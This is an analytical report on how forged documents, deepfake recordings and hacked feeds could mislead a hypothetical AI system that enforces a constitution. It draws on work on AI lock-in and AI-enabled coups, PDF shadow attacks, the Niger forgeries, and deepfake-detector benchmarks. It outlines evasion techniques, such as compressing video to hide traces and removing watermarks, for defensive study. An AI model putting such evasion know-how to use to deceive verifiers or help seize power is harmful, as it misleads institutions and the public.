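# Forged Documents, Synthetic Media and Hacked Data Feeds as Attacks on Automated Verification of Official Acts

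## What an automated enforcer would have to verify

An official act is a vote, decree, ratification or authorization that changes what a set of rules permits. Courts, banks, land registries and armies routinely act on such events, though hardly any of the people involved witnessed them. They rely on a certified copy, a broadcast, or a notice in the official gazette, the journal in which a state publishes its laws. Automated verification uses software to check documents, recordings and data, and then treats the act as having happened or not.

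Anyone who can falsify the inputs to software that verifies official acts can mislead it. A forger can produce a decree that no minister signed. Synthetic media, meaning images, audio or video that AI has made or altered, can show a speaker announcing a result that never occurred (a deepfake, if it imitates a real person). An intruder can insert a false entry into a feed, a machine-readable stream of records or announcements from an institution. The harm depends on what the software does next. The extreme case is an automated enforcer, an AI system that applies constitutional rules and changes its conduct when it concludes that a lawful amendment has passed. No such system exists, so evidence about how one might fail comes from related cases such as hacked official systems, contracts that settle automatically, and tests of AI models and technical standards.

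### AI systems as enforcers of a constitution

*AGI and Lock-in*, an essay by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues at length that AI could hold a constitution in place. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The essay dates from October 2022, according to the author page for Shulman at Forethought, a research organisation.

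Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes how a country, company or coalition that dominates the world militarily could fix a constitution permanently. It would train an AGI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it. It would then either let the AGI run the country or build all military and police robots to obey the constitution and defer to the AGI in a dispute. It would store copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, in several places, so that destroying one copy would achieve little. From time to time, operators would reload the original copy to check that the versions in use still had the goals they started with. The essay compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

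Forethought adds that a single country could do the same within its borders without dominating the world, and that two countries could bind themselves to a treaty this way if each could verify that the other's military and police AI would obey it.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that a leader who can replace soldiers and officials with loyal AI systems no longer needs the human cooperation on which coups have depended. One remedy is AI that follows the law whoever gives the orders. Governments are still far from using AI in either way. Kolt's *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) mentions a Brazilian city that used AI to draft legislation in 2023. Kolt expects AI agents to move from fraud detection and traffic fines towards deciding which laws to enforce, and against whom.

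Forethought's procedure secures the machine's goals and strength but doesn't supply facts about parliament. A reloaded original may be the best available authority on what an amendment clause means, but it has no better information about last week's vote than any other copy.

### Why amendments have to get through

An enforcer that treated its first text as final would be much easier to protect, but it would breach that text, because the amendment clause is one of the rules it exists to enforce. There are also practical reasons not to treat the text as final. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), a paper on written rules for robots, points out that nobody can fully predict the future, so no constitution can guarantee the outcome its drafters intended. Kolt worries that if AI agents detected and punished every infraction, people trying to challenge a law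 could face sanctions before they had properly put their case to a court.

The usual compromise is to make amendment possible but hard. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026), a research agenda for AI agents that manage buildings, includes this in its definition of a constitution. Changing the higher rules must take a more demanding procedure than changing ordinary ones, and a mechanism separate from the agents must do the enforcing. That mechanism is a digital twin, a running simulation of the physical system. The paper acknowledges that a twin suffers from calibration error and sensor drift, and that a constitution with a fallible verifier "inherits that fallibility". An automated enforcer of a national constitution would rely on the clerk's office, the gazette and the broadcaster in place of sensors.

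Some systems avoid most of this difficulty by recording votes on the same system that enforces the result. Cardano, for example, is a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers keep in sync. Votes under its Voltaire scheme are entries on that ledger, so the software can count them without relying on a witness. *Cardano's Voltaire Governance* (2026) explains that governance actions under the scheme can change the conditions for their own approval. The paper leaves open whether rules about changing rules should be the hardest to change, and which limits a script can enforce (a cap on treasury withdrawals is an easy case) and which need human judgement. When an assembly votes in a building, an automated enforcer has no such ledger and must rely on reports of the vote.

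### An invented assembly

In a hypothetical country, the constitution limits a president to two terms, and abolishing the limit takes 100 votes in the 150-member assembly. The president is near the end of a second term. An automated enforcer directs the country's police and military robots, which will stop taking the president's orders on the day the term ends unless the assembly has abolished the limit.

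A real vote would leave several traces:

- a roll-call record, listing how each member voted
- the text of the amendment, with the presiding officer's digital signature
- a notice in the gazette
- a broadcast of the session
- statements by members, including angry ones from those who lost.

Suppose the enforcer receives a claim that the vote has passed, and that one such claim in a hundred is genuine. No one has measured the actual share, but a low figure is reasonable because a two-thirds vote to lift a term limit is rare and a false report of one is easy to make.

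If only 1 per cent of claims are genuine, even a check with a low error rate can be unreliable. Out of 10,000 claims, 100 would be genuine and 9,900 false. A check that passed every genuine claim and stopped 99 per cent of the false ones would still let 99 false claims through, so nearly half of the claims it accepted would be false. To accept only about one false claim for every hundred genuine ones, it would have to stop all but one of the 9,900 false claims. An enforcer that rejected every claim unread would be right 99 per cent of the time, but it would block all of the assembly's lawful amendments.

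### The evidence chain

An official act reaches an automated enforcer through an evidence chain. The act is recorded, published and transmitted, then the enforcer reads it and makes a decision. An attack can occur at any of these steps.

| Step | In the invented assembly | How an attack enters |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Members vote in the chamber | Threats or bribes produce a real vote, which no check of the evidence will catch |
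| Record | The clerk enters the roll call and the presiding officer signs the text | A forger invents the record, or someone with access changes the tally |
| Publication | The gazette prints the notice and the broadcaster shows the session | A false notice goes out through the genuine channel, or a fake video imitates the broadcast |
| Transmission | Feeds carry the records to the enforcer | An intruder alters, replaces, delays or blocks the data |
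| Reading | An AI model extracts the content of each source | The model misreads a document or takes a fabricated one at face value |
| Decision | The enforcer weighs the sources and keeps or changes its rules | Copies of one falsehood pass for separate confirmations, or a false denial discredits genuine records |

Where an attack enters the system determines which comparisons can expose it. An intruder who alters the feed leaves the clerk's own record unchanged, so comparing the two reveals the change. But if the clerk's tally is wrong from the start, the gazette and the feed both carry the wrong number, and comparing them shows only that they agree. Members' statements are useful in that case because they don't pass through the clerk's office, and each of the 150 members remembers at least one vote.

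A vote can take place and still be unlawful. The assembly might really have voted 100 to 50, but with too little notice or while troops stood outside. Deciding whether that vote was lawful requires legal judgement, even with perfect evidence of the roll call.

### False acceptance and false rejection

False acceptance means concluding that an act took place when it did not. In the example, the president gains most from it if 100 votes are out of reach. A hostile foreign state might also want it, because it would leave the country with a disputed presidency and the robots on the wrong side.

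False rejection means concluding that a genuine act did not take place. If the assembly really has abolished the limit, the president's opponents have a motive to cause this error. If the assembly had instead voted to strip the presidency of its emergency powers, the president would want the enforcer to dismiss the record as a forgery. The attacker may not need to fabricate anything. Because everyone knows that fakes exist, a person can gain by calling genuine evidence fake, a benefit known as the liar's dividend.

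An enforcer that suspends judgement on an amendment keeps applying the old rule, so on the last day of the term, staying undecided has the same effect as rejecting the amendment.

A false rejection is also easier to undo than a false acceptance. After a false rejection, the assembly can vote again in front of more cameras, and members can come forward, although the robots may be refusing lawful orders in the meantime. After a false acceptance, the president stays in office under the enforcer's protection, with influence over the offices that would have to issue a correction. The design that Forethought describes would make matters worse, because every military and police robot defers to the same AGI and one wrong conclusion would reach all of them at once. There is therefore a good case for tolerating more false rejections to reduce false acceptances when an amendment extends someone's power.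 The case is weaker when an amendment takes power away, because the person losing it would want delay.

### Hashes, signatures, certificates and oracles

Many defences of the chain use cryptographic tools, which can firmly establish facts about files and keys but do not by themselves establish whether 100 members voted yes.

A hash is a short value computed from a file, and changing even a comma in the file changes the hash. An enforcer that holds the hash of the authentic amendment can tell at once whether a copy differs from it. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* suggests taking a reference hash of a robot's constitution and checking it regularly against official versions on trusted servers, but leaves system security to later work. Such a scheme would depend almost entirely on the security of the servers, because a person who can replace the official version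 can also replace its hash.

A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular secret key signed particular data. Anyone can check it with the matching public key, which the signer publishes. A forger without the presiding officer's key cannot produce a signature that passes this check, but the check does not detect a thief who signs with a stolen key or a presiding officer who signs an amendment nobody voted on.

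The enforcer also needs a way to link a public key to an office. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named person, device or organisation, and it can be revoked, for instance if the matching private key is stolen. The enforcer must therefore trust whoever issues the certificates. A government that controlled the issuer could certify a new presiding officer overnight.

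Automatic contracts are probably the systems in use today that most resemble an automated enforcer, and some have already settled on the basis of tampered data. Such a contract is a program, usually on a blockchain, that moves money when a condition is met. It can't access outside information such as prices or election results directly, so a mechanism called an oracle supplies it.

### Outsiders, insiders and governments

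An outsider, someone without authorised access to official systems, can send the enforcer a forged text, circulate a fake recording of the session or build a copy of the gazette's website. Signatures defeat much of this because the outsider lacks the keys. But an outsider who breaks into the gazette's server gains some of the access its staff have.

An insider has legitimate access to some part of those systems. The insider might be a clerk who edits the roll call, a contractor who runs the gazette's publishing software, or an officer with a signing key. The false record comes from the right office with a valid signature, so it passes every check on its origin. But an insider's access is usually narrow, which limits what they can falsify. A clerk who changes 90 votes to 100 cannot alter the broadcast or stop the members who voted no from saying so.

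An incumbent government that controls the systems faces far fewer limits. If it appoints the clerk, runs the gazette, licenses the broadcaster and supervises the certificate issuer, it can make all the official records agree. This is a shared compromise, a single attack or error that makes several apparently separate sources wrong together. The government can also shut down the feeds after a genuine vote goes against it, and pressure members to stay silent.

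An automated enforcer meant to stop leaders from using AI to keep power would most need to withstand false evidence from those leaders. Kolt warns that AI enforcement could give unprecedented legal power to the people who control the AI agents. Someone who controlled the evidence would gain some of that power without controlling the agents. A president who could not retrain the enforcer or reach copies of it stored abroad could still mislead it by falsifying the vote, without changing its goals.

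## Forged documents

Someone who wants to fake a vote can start by forging its paperwork. In the hypothetical assembly, that means the signed amendment, the roll call and perhaps a page of the gazette. Officials tend to accept such documents because they resemble earlier ones from the same office, with the same enacting formula, crest and layout, an officer's signature, and a reference number that points to an entry in a register.

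A checker can test some of these features with nothing but the document, though most need a comparison with something outside it.

| Feature | What the document alone can reveal | What the checker must get elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Contradictions, bad grammar, dates in an impossible order | Who held which office on the date, and which laws were in force |
| Form | Pages that don't match one another | Genuine documents from the same office and period |
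| Handwritten signature | Very little | Genuine specimens |
| Digital signature | Whether the signed data has changed, if the file includes the public key | Proof that the key belongs to the office and that its certificate is still valid |
| Reference number | A number that conflicts with others in the text | The register entry under that number |

A careful forger can satisfy everything in the middle column, so a lack of internal errors is only weak evidence that a document is genuine. Checking the register is a stronger test if the checker finds the register independently and nobody has added a false entry to it. An address printed on the document is not enough, because a forger can make it point to a fake register.

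### The Niger letters

Before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, the American and British governments claimed that Iraq had tried to buy uranium in Africa. President George W. Bush cited the British claim in his State of the Union address that January (Carnegie Endowment, 2004). Much of the American evidence traced back to about a dozen forged pages of letters and related papers, in which Niger appeared to agree to sell Iraq the uranium.

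The forged Niger documents contained glaring mistakes. One letter had a "childlike" signature that clearly did not belong to Niger's president, according to sources who spoke to CNN (2003). Another was dated October 2000 but was on the paper of a military government from the 1980s and had the signature of a man who had not been foreign minister for 14 years. The Independent reported that parts of the crests were missing. The Christian Science Monitor's *Yellowcake to 'Plamegate'* reports that a State Department analyst had noticed an odd validation stamp. He had also seen a companion paper about a joint Iraqi and Iranian military campaign against the world powers, run from Niger's embassy in Rome.

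A reader who had only the letters would notice few of these errors. To see that the minister's signature was impossible, for example, the reader would have to know when he left office.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, had staff who could determine whether the papers were genuine. Jacques Baute, who led its Iraq team, recalls in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a video series from the US national laboratory PNNL, that this took a couple of hours with the papers. Louis Charbonneau, who covered the inspections for Reuters, wrote in BusinessLIVE (2023) that Baute also needed a few Google searches. Getting the papers had taken weeks according to Charbonneau and months according to Baute.

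Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, gave the UN Security Council a more formal explanation on 7 March 2003, in *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*. His staff had obtained genuine correspondence from several parts of Niger's government and compared its form, format, contents and signatures with those of the suspect papers. Iraq and Niger both denied the deal when questioned, and Iraq suggested that an official's visit to Niger in 1999 might have led to the reports. The IAEA concluded that the papers were not authentic, and outside experts agreed. The CIA accepted the finding on 11 March in *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003).

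### How the letters got so far

For most of the time American officials discussed the purported uranium sale, the CIA had no copy of the letters. The Office of the Vice President's *CIA Paper on Purported Iraq-Niger Uranium Deal*, a memo with a CIA chronology of April 2003 attached, shows that the agency began circulating a foreign intelligence service's account of the sale in October 2001. In February 2002, CIA analysts noted that the information came only from that service and lacked crucial details.

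In October 2002 an Italian journalist gave copies of the papers to the US embassy in Rome. Her source wanted 15,000 euros for them. The embassy shared the papers with the CIA, which kept no copies because the embassy was sending a set to the State Department. The department's intelligence bureau doubted the deal and offered the CIA copies, but the handover never took place and the CIA did not press for it. In January 2003 the bureau warned twice that the papers looked like forgeries. A CIA officer discovered only then that the agency had no copies.

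The CIA received a translation on 7 February, after Bush's speech and after American officials had passed copies of the originals to the IAEA. The translation left out the errors in format and grammar that would have helped an examiner most.

Other governments seemed to support the claim. In November 2002, a French official told the State Department that France had information about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger. Baute later explained that the first French assessment was based on the same papers, so it did not independently confirm the claim. Britain insisted that it had separate intelligence but, The Independent reported, refused to share it with the IAEA.

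Baute blames analysts' habit of shaping their work to please their superiors, who at the time expected proof that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme, though he offers this as his own interpretation. The chronology also supports a more mundane explanation, that for months nobody at the CIA with the right knowledge read the actual documents.

An automated enforcer could repeat that mistake if one program extracted the text of a document and another judged the document from that text alone. The second program could not detect an outdated crest. It would need the original file and genuine documents from the same office and date for comparison.

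Proof that a document is forged also doesn't prove that what it says is false. ElBaradei concluded that the allegations based on these papers were unfounded, but promised to follow up any new evidence. In the invented assembly, somebody could circulate a clumsy forgery of an amendment that really had passed, hoping that the enforcer would dismiss the amendment along with the forgery. The enforcer should discard the forged paper and not count it as evidence for or against the amendment.

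### Forgeries made with AI

A forger with a current language model would probably avoid most of the mistakes in the Niger letters, because the model could correct the grammar and check who was foreign minister in October 2000. Detection would then depend more on traces in the image or file and on comparison with genuine documents.

*THEMIS* (2026), a benchmark for detecting fraud in scientific papers, gives some idea of how well multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, find such traces. In one test, models had to distinguish authentic figure panels from AI-generated ones and mark the forged region. In the results below, accuracy is the share of correct verdicts, and overlap is the area common to the marked and forged regions divided by the total area they cover together.

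| Model | Accuracy | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 44.26% | 19.33% |
| o4-mini-high | 35.67% | 19.79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.90% | 47.20% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 51.06% | 35.57% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro marked the forged regions best of these four but had by far the worst accuracy. A model can evidently mark the right region and still give the wrong verdict, so a persuasive explanation is a poor reason to trust the verdict.

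These scores fall far short of the 99 per cent check that was still too weak for the invented assembly. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. A figure panel also has little in common with a decree, which is mostly text. An enforcer would also need to know how many of the errors were false acceptances and how many were false rejections, which a single accuracy figure doesn't show.

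Developers have also built specialist image detectors around language models, starting with FakeShield, which explains its verdict and marks the altered area. According to *ReAlign* (2026), most of these detectors are still expensive to run and struggle to detect low-level traces, the small irregularities that editing or generation leaves in an image. This weakness matters for scanned roll calls, because changing a total from 90 to 100 alters only a few characters and leaves the page looking plausible.

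Other tools examine the file instead of the picture. Tools such as PDFiD and ExifTool list a PDF's metadata and traces of earlier revisions, but the user has to interpret them. *TrustPaper for forged PDF with Issuer Fingerprints* (2026) describes a system that compares a PDF with genuine ones from the issuer it names, then gives a score and a verdict. The IAEA did something similar with Niger's correspondence. The system works on files without a digital signature, which is useful because most certificates that offices issue have none.

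TrustPaper grades attackers by what they know. Its system is meant to catch those at the lowest level, who edit a file with ordinary software and leave traces. It would probably do little against an insider at the gazette, because the insider's false notice would have much the same fingerprint as a true one.

A checker can also test a document's contents against explicit rules. *Generation of Programmatic Rules for Document Forgery Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) describes language models that write plausibility checks in Python. The researchers first trained the models on code and instructions, then on existing checks and the properties of documents. They tested whether the code ran, and then how well the checks detected forgeries the models had not seen.

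A rule that checked each signatory against a list of office holders would have stopped the foreign minister's letter. People can read such a rule and see why a document failed it. But the rule catches only the inconsistency its author had in mind, and a forger who knows the rule can comply with it.

### PDFs that change after signing

A digital signature should make most of this investigation unnecessary, since any change to the signed data makes the check fail. But the PDF format allows additions after signing. Software can save a change by adding it to the end of the file and leaving the earlier content in place. *A Technique for the Detection of PDF Tampering or Forgery* (2025) explains that signing relies on this method, because the signature is itself an addition. Several people can sign the same file one after another, so a program that checks the first signature has to tolerate some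 later additions and decide which are harmless.

Researchers at Ruhr University Bochum in Germany showed how attackers could exploit that tolerance. Mladenov and colleagues found ways to alter a signed PDF without invalidating its signature. Most such attacks use malformed additions, which stricter software can in principle reject. Mainka and colleagues then described shadow attacks, in which the additions comply with the PDF standard.

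In a shadow attack, the attacker prepares the file before anyone signs it. One version hides text from the signer behind an image, and a later addition changes what is visible. Another replaces the visible content after signing. A third puts a second document inside the file and directs the viewer to it after signing. The presiding officer of the invented assembly might sign a bill on library opening hours, and the enforcer might then read an abolition of the term limit under the same valid signature.

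According to *A Technique for the Detection of PDF Tampering or Forgery*, protections against these attacks concentrate on the signature and are hard to extend to the rest of the document. An enforcer could protect itself further by discarding everything added to the file after the officer signed it and displaying the signed version. It would also have to judge the displayed page, because a program that only extracts text might pick up the words behind the image.

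The safest course is probably to avoid the format for constitutional amendments and have the officer sign plain text, which has no layers to hide anything in.

### The enrolled-bill rule

Courts face a version of the enforcer's problem when someone claims that a published law never passed. Under the enrolled-bill rule, American federal courts treat a signed copy of the bill as conclusive evidence that Congress passed the text. This copy, the "enrolled bill", is printed after both chambers pass the bill, and their presiding officers sign it before it goes to the president.

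The rule comes from the US Supreme Court's decision in *Field v. Clark* (1892). Importers wanted a refund of duties paid under an 1890 tariff law. They pointed out that the House and Senate journals, the official records of proceedings, contained a section on tobacco tax rebates that was missing from the signed act. They argued that the two chambers had passed a different bill, so the whole act was void.

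The Court agreed that a bill could not be law unless Congress had passed it, whoever had signed it. But it held that judges could not use the congressional journals to show that a signed bill had never passed. Under the ruling, a bill's authentication is "complete and unimpeachable" once the presiding officers have signed it in open session, the president has approved it, and officials have placed it in the public archives.

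The justices reasoned that courts owed respect to a co-equal branch of government and that large public and private interests depended on the published statutes. They also considered the journals weaker evidence than the signed act. The Court quoted New Jersey Chief Justice Beasley, who observed that clerks compiled such journals from hasty notes in a crowded chamber. He warned that if journals could defeat a statute, anyone with access to them could destroy a law by inserting a few lines or changing a name.

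The importers objected that the rule would let the presiding officers impose a law that nobody had passed. The Court thought this "too remote" to consider, because the clerks and the committees on enrolled bills would have to join the conspiracy. State courts disagreed about whether the signed act was conclusive. North Carolina and Texas held that it was, while Ohio, Virginia and Wisconsin, among others, let the journals override it.

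In 1922 the Supreme Court extended the principle to constitutional amendments in *Leser v. Garnett*. Tennessee and West Virginia had officially notified the secretary of state that they had ratified the Nineteenth Amendment. The Court held that this notice bound him and that his proclamation bound the courts.

### The Deficit Reduction Act of 2005

A copying error tested the rule. The Senate passed a budget bill that limited certain Medicare payments for medical equipment to 13 months. A Senate clerk preparing the copy for the House mistakenly changed the figure to 36, and the House voted on that version. When the bill came back, the clerk noticed the error and changed the figure back to 13 in the enrolled copy. The presiding officers signed that copy, and President Bush signed it on 8 February 2006.

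Public Citizen, a consumer group that often goes to court, sued because the act also raised the fee for filing a federal civil case from $250 to $350. It argued that the act was invalid because the chambers had never passed the same text. In *Public Citizen v. United States District Court for the District of Columbia*, Judge Edwards (2007) assumed the group's account of the error was true but ruled against it because the signed copy existed, so the court could not look at the rest of the record. Edwards quoted a passage in *Field v. Clark* that accepted, for the sake of certainty, that a provision might occasionally become law "through mistake, or even fraud."

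The rule covers only whether a bill passed. Edwards noted that courts may still use other evidence to interpret a law, and *Field v. Clark* left them free to decide whether the law is constitutional.

### If an enforcer copied the rule

An enforcer that adopted the rule would only need to authenticate one text and the required signatures, and it could ignore every discrepancy in the lesser records. This would prevent a clerk from blocking a genuine amendment by tampering with the roll call, or a president who had just lost the emergency powers from keeping them by finding a wrong figure in a draft.

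An enforcer that required identical texts would have rejected the whole Deficit Reduction Act, including its relief for victims of Hurricane Katrina, because one number differed. Ignoring small differences wouldn't solve the problem either, because in the invented assembly the difference between 99 and 100 votes determines whether the term limit is abolished.

Under the rule, the enforcer would have no defence against a false act with genuine signatures. The conspiracy that the Supreme Court dismissed in 1892 needed many people to cooperate, but a thief who copied the right digital signing keys could forge an act without them. In the invented assembly, only the presiding officer signs, so a president could stay in office indefinitely with that officer's help alone.

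The Court's reasons also apply poorly to an automated enforcer. Judges defer to Congress as an equal branch, but an automated enforcer is meant to resist officials who may be lying. Mistakes under the American rule have also usually been easy to fix. Congress passed the missing tobacco section as a separate law in its next session, and it could have changed 13 months to 36 at any time. A forged amendment that kept a president in power would be much harder to reverse.

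The rule in Ohio and Virginia would make forgery harder, because a false amendment would need both a signature and a matching journal. It would also let whoever keeps the journal veto genuine amendments, which was Beasley's objection.

An enforcer could combine the two approaches. It could require the signed text for an amendment that extends someone's power, and reject it if the roll call or other records contradict it. If an amendment takes power away, the enforcer could treat the signature as conclusive. It would then be vulnerable to an opponent of the president who stole the presiding officer's key and forged an amendment abolishing the president's powers.

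## Fake recordings and live video of sessions and speeches

A recording of the session could expose a forged amendment, because a forger who has stolen the presiding officer's signing key still has no footage of 100 members voting yes. But the forger may be able to fake that footage too. What the fake would prove to an automated enforcer that accepted it depends on how the forger made it.

A fabricated recording shows something that never happened, such as the presiding officer announcing that the term limit has been abolished. Even a genuine recording of that speech would prove only that the officer said so, and the enforcer would still need the roll call. A fabricated speech is more dangerous when the speech is itself the official act. If a constitution lets the president declare martial law in a televised address, the recording is nearly all the proof.

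An altered recording starts with footage of a real session. Suppose the assembly voted 90 to 60, ten short of the required 100, and the forger changes "ninety" to "a hundred" in the presiding officer's announcement. The chamber, the date and the members' clothes would match other footage of the day, so most comparisons would support the fake. If believed, it would be taken as proof that the vote passed. *Lip-Focused Audio-Visual Consistency Detects Speech Content Manipulation beyond Coarse Synchronization* (2026) describes two versions of this attack, which changes what a speaker says but not who appears. The weaker version lays different audio over the original video, and the stronger one also regenerates the mouth so that the lips fit the new words.

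In a live impersonation, the forger imitates someone during a call. An enforcer who doubts a document might call the presiding officer to check it. If a convincing impostor answered, the enforcer would believe the officer had confirmed the document and would stop doubting it.

### Two presidents who never spoke

On 16 March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a video appeared to show President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their arms. Hackers also put messages in his name on the news ticker of the television channel Ukraine 24, urging people to stop fighting, according to DFRLab's *Russian War Report* (2022). The channel said the hackers had also broken into the "Today" news website, in a statement that appears in Snopes' *Bad Deepfake of Zelenskyy Shared on Ukraine News Site in Reported Hack* (2022).

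Fortune (2022) described the fake video of Ukrainian President Zelensky as showing his head "planted crudely on a pale, motionless body", and Tech Policy Press' *Purported Deepfake of Ukrainian President Zelensky Aired on Television Station Website* (2022) noted that the voice didn't match other recordings of him. An earlier notice had warned the public to expect deepfakes. John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab, a research group that studies digital threats, told Fortune that the fake failed partly because Zelensky could respond quickly. Scott-Railton warned against assuming that later fakes would be as badly made.

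The second case is closer to the enforcer's problem because it involved a false official act. Semafor reported that on 5 June 2023, television and radio stations in Belgorod, Voronezh and Rostov, near the Ukrainian border, broadcast an address in which President Vladimir Putin seemed to declare martial law and warn of a general mobilisation. According to DW, he also seemed to say that Ukrainian troops had invaded three Russian regions and that a general evacuation was under way.

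Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said that Putin had made no such appeal and that hackers had broken into Radio Mir and some other networks. The Moscow Times (2023) reported that authorities in the affected regions also blamed hackers and told residents there was "no reason for concern". Bloomberg found no indication of who was responsible or how they had produced Putin's voice and image.

DW noted that some residents had left areas near the border in the days before the false address, so an enforcer that compared the address with recent news would have found partial support for it. The Kremlin's denial established that the address was fake, but such a denial would help an enforcer only when outsiders made the fake. A government that had faked a vote itself would not issue a denial, and one that regretted a genuine address could call it a deepfake.

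### A meeting full of impostors

The best-known live impersonation was used to steal from Arup, a London-based design firm. In mid-January 2024, an employee in its Hong Kong finance department received a message that appeared to come from the chief financial officer in Britain. The South China Morning Post reported that the sender claimed the company needed to carry out a secret transaction. Fortune (2024) reported that the employee was suspicious at first but put his doubts aside after a video call with people he took for the financial officer and other colleagues.

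The people on the call looked and sounded like Arup staff. Police said the fraudsters had made the fakes from past video conferences, Construction Management reported. The employee sent HK$200 million, about US$26 million, to five bank accounts in 15 transfers. He discovered the fraud only when he spoke to head office. By the time police received a report on 29 January, the money was gone, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024).

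Several colleagues seemed to confirm the instruction to the employee, but the same fraudsters had produced every face they showed on the call. An enforcer that called five members of the assembly through one compromised link could likewise mistake a single source for five independent confirmations. It would be safer to call each member separately, using contact details obtained before the dispute began. The conversation with head office exposed the fraud because it took place outside the fraudsters' call, and it would have prevented the loss if it had come before the first transfer.

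In mid-2025 an impostor used AI-generated voice messages to pose as Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state. According to a State Department cable of 3 July 2025, reported by the Washington Post, the impostor contacted three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress. An American official told the Associated Press that the attempts had failed. If one had succeeded, a foreign minister might have repeated a false statement in good faith, and an enforcer could have mistaken that for independent confirmation.

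### How detectors work

People exposed the Zelensky, Putin and Arup fakes mainly by asking or hearing from the real person or organisation. A deepfake detector examines the recording instead. It is usually a neural network that scores how likely each recording is to be fake, and its operator chooses a cutoff score above which to reject recordings. A lower cutoff stops more fakes but also rejects more genuine recordings.

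In *Combating Falsification of Speech Videos with Live Optical Signatures (Extended Version)*, Schwartz, Yan and colleagues (2025) sort deepfake detectors by the evidence they use. Some test for physical inconsistencies, such as unnatural lip movements. Some compare the habits of the speaker in the video, such as head movements, with those of the real person. Others rely on pixel patterns that a network has learned from examples of deepfakes.

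The first two approaches can be as specific as linking facial movements to particular words, as *Watch Those Words* (2021) does. Its plot of how far Barack Obama tilted his head each time he said "Hi" clearly separates the real videos from the fake ones. A method like this needs plenty of genuine footage, which a long-serving presiding officer would have and a newly elected one might not.

*Watch Those Words* also points out that many deepfake detectors ignore speech, so they would classify untouched video with a dubbed soundtrack as real. The detector in *Lip-Focused Audio-Visual Consistency Detects Speech Content Manipulation beyond Coarse Synchronization* addresses this by comparing the sound with mouth movements frame by frame. Neighbouring sounds affect how a person forms each word, and replacement speech can disturb these patterns even when lips and voice seem to be in time. But the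 method needs a clear view of the mouth, which a wide shot of a debating chamber rarely gives.

A forger can also add the signs of authenticity that a detector checks for. Each heartbeat slightly changes the colour of a person's face, and one group of detectors measured that change to tell real faces from generated ones. Schwartz and colleagues note that other researchers then evaded these detectors by generating faces with a realistic pulse.

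A detector trained on the output of older generators learns the traces those generators leave, so it may miss fakes from a new generator that leaves different ones. Compression also makes fakes harder to detect, because it discards fine detail, where many of the traces are, and adds distortions to real and fake recordings alike. A forger can therefore hide evidence by saving a video at lower quality. An enforcer should get the original file from the broadcaster where it can, since a copy from social media has probably been compressed several times.

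### Results outside the laboratory

The best record of this drop in performance comes from Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*. They collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as possible fakes during 2024, then ran existing detectors on them. The material came from 88 websites and was in 52 languages.

The table shows the AUC of three open-source video detectors. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher fakeness score than a randomly chosen genuine video. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

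| Detector | AUC on earlier test sets | AUC on Deepfake-Eval-2024 |
|---|---|---|
| GenConViT | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| FTCN | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Styleflow | 0.95 | 0.51 |

Two of the three did little or no better than guessing. The paper's abstract gives the average fall for video as 50 per cent, but the fall calculated from these scores is about 41 per cent.

Commercial detectors did better, but none of the 22 for video, audio or images reached 90 per cent accuracy. The most accurate video detector, in its December 2024 version, classified 78 per cent of items correctly. Chandra and colleagues estimate that trained human analysts would classify at least 90 per cent of items correctly, because two analysts labelling the same item disagreed less than 10 per cent of the time. This estimate is rough because two analysts can agree and both be wrong.

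Retraining on recent examples improved accuracy a good deal. After GenConViT was trained on 60 per cent of the collection, it classified 75 per cent of the remaining videos correctly, nearly matching the best commercial product. An enforcer would therefore need a constant supply of new fakes for training, and its detector would always be somewhat behind the newest generator.

Several of the errors would matter in a parliament. Accuracy was 31 per cent lower on videos in which only some faces were fake, and 17.4 per cent lower when the manipulation affected something other than a face. A forger could exploit these weaknesses by altering one member's face in a crowded chamber or changing the numbers on the voting display. Retrained audio detectors were about 7 per cent less accurate for languages other than English and about 18 per cent less accurate for clips with background music.

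The collection differs from what an enforcer would receive. People tended to submit recordings they couldn't judge themselves, which made the test harder. But the researchers made it easier by leaving out items their own analysts couldn't label and by not counting files on which a detector failed to run. All the material is from 2024, and generators and detectors have changed since.

*Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) summarises several other tests that found similar weaknesses. In one, most open-source detectors failed after simple reductions in quality. In another, leading detectors' accuracy fell towards chance on AI-made images that had fooled people. The paper promotes its own detector, which is a motive for stressing the failures of others, but other groups ran the tests it cites.

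### Asking a chatbot

An enforcer built on a general AI model might ask the model whether a video is real. Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), in *AI Fools Itself*, report that NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims in the media, tested this approach. Its analysts used Sora, OpenAI's video generator, to make 20 videos presenting claims known to be false. They used a free online tool to remove the visible moving logo that Sora puts on its videos. They then uploaded versions with and without the logo to three chatbots and asked about each video, "is this real" and "is this AI-generated".

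| Chatbot | Failures without the logo | Failures with the logo |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 95% | 30% |
| ChatGPT | 92.5% | 7.5% |
| Gemini | 78% | 0% |

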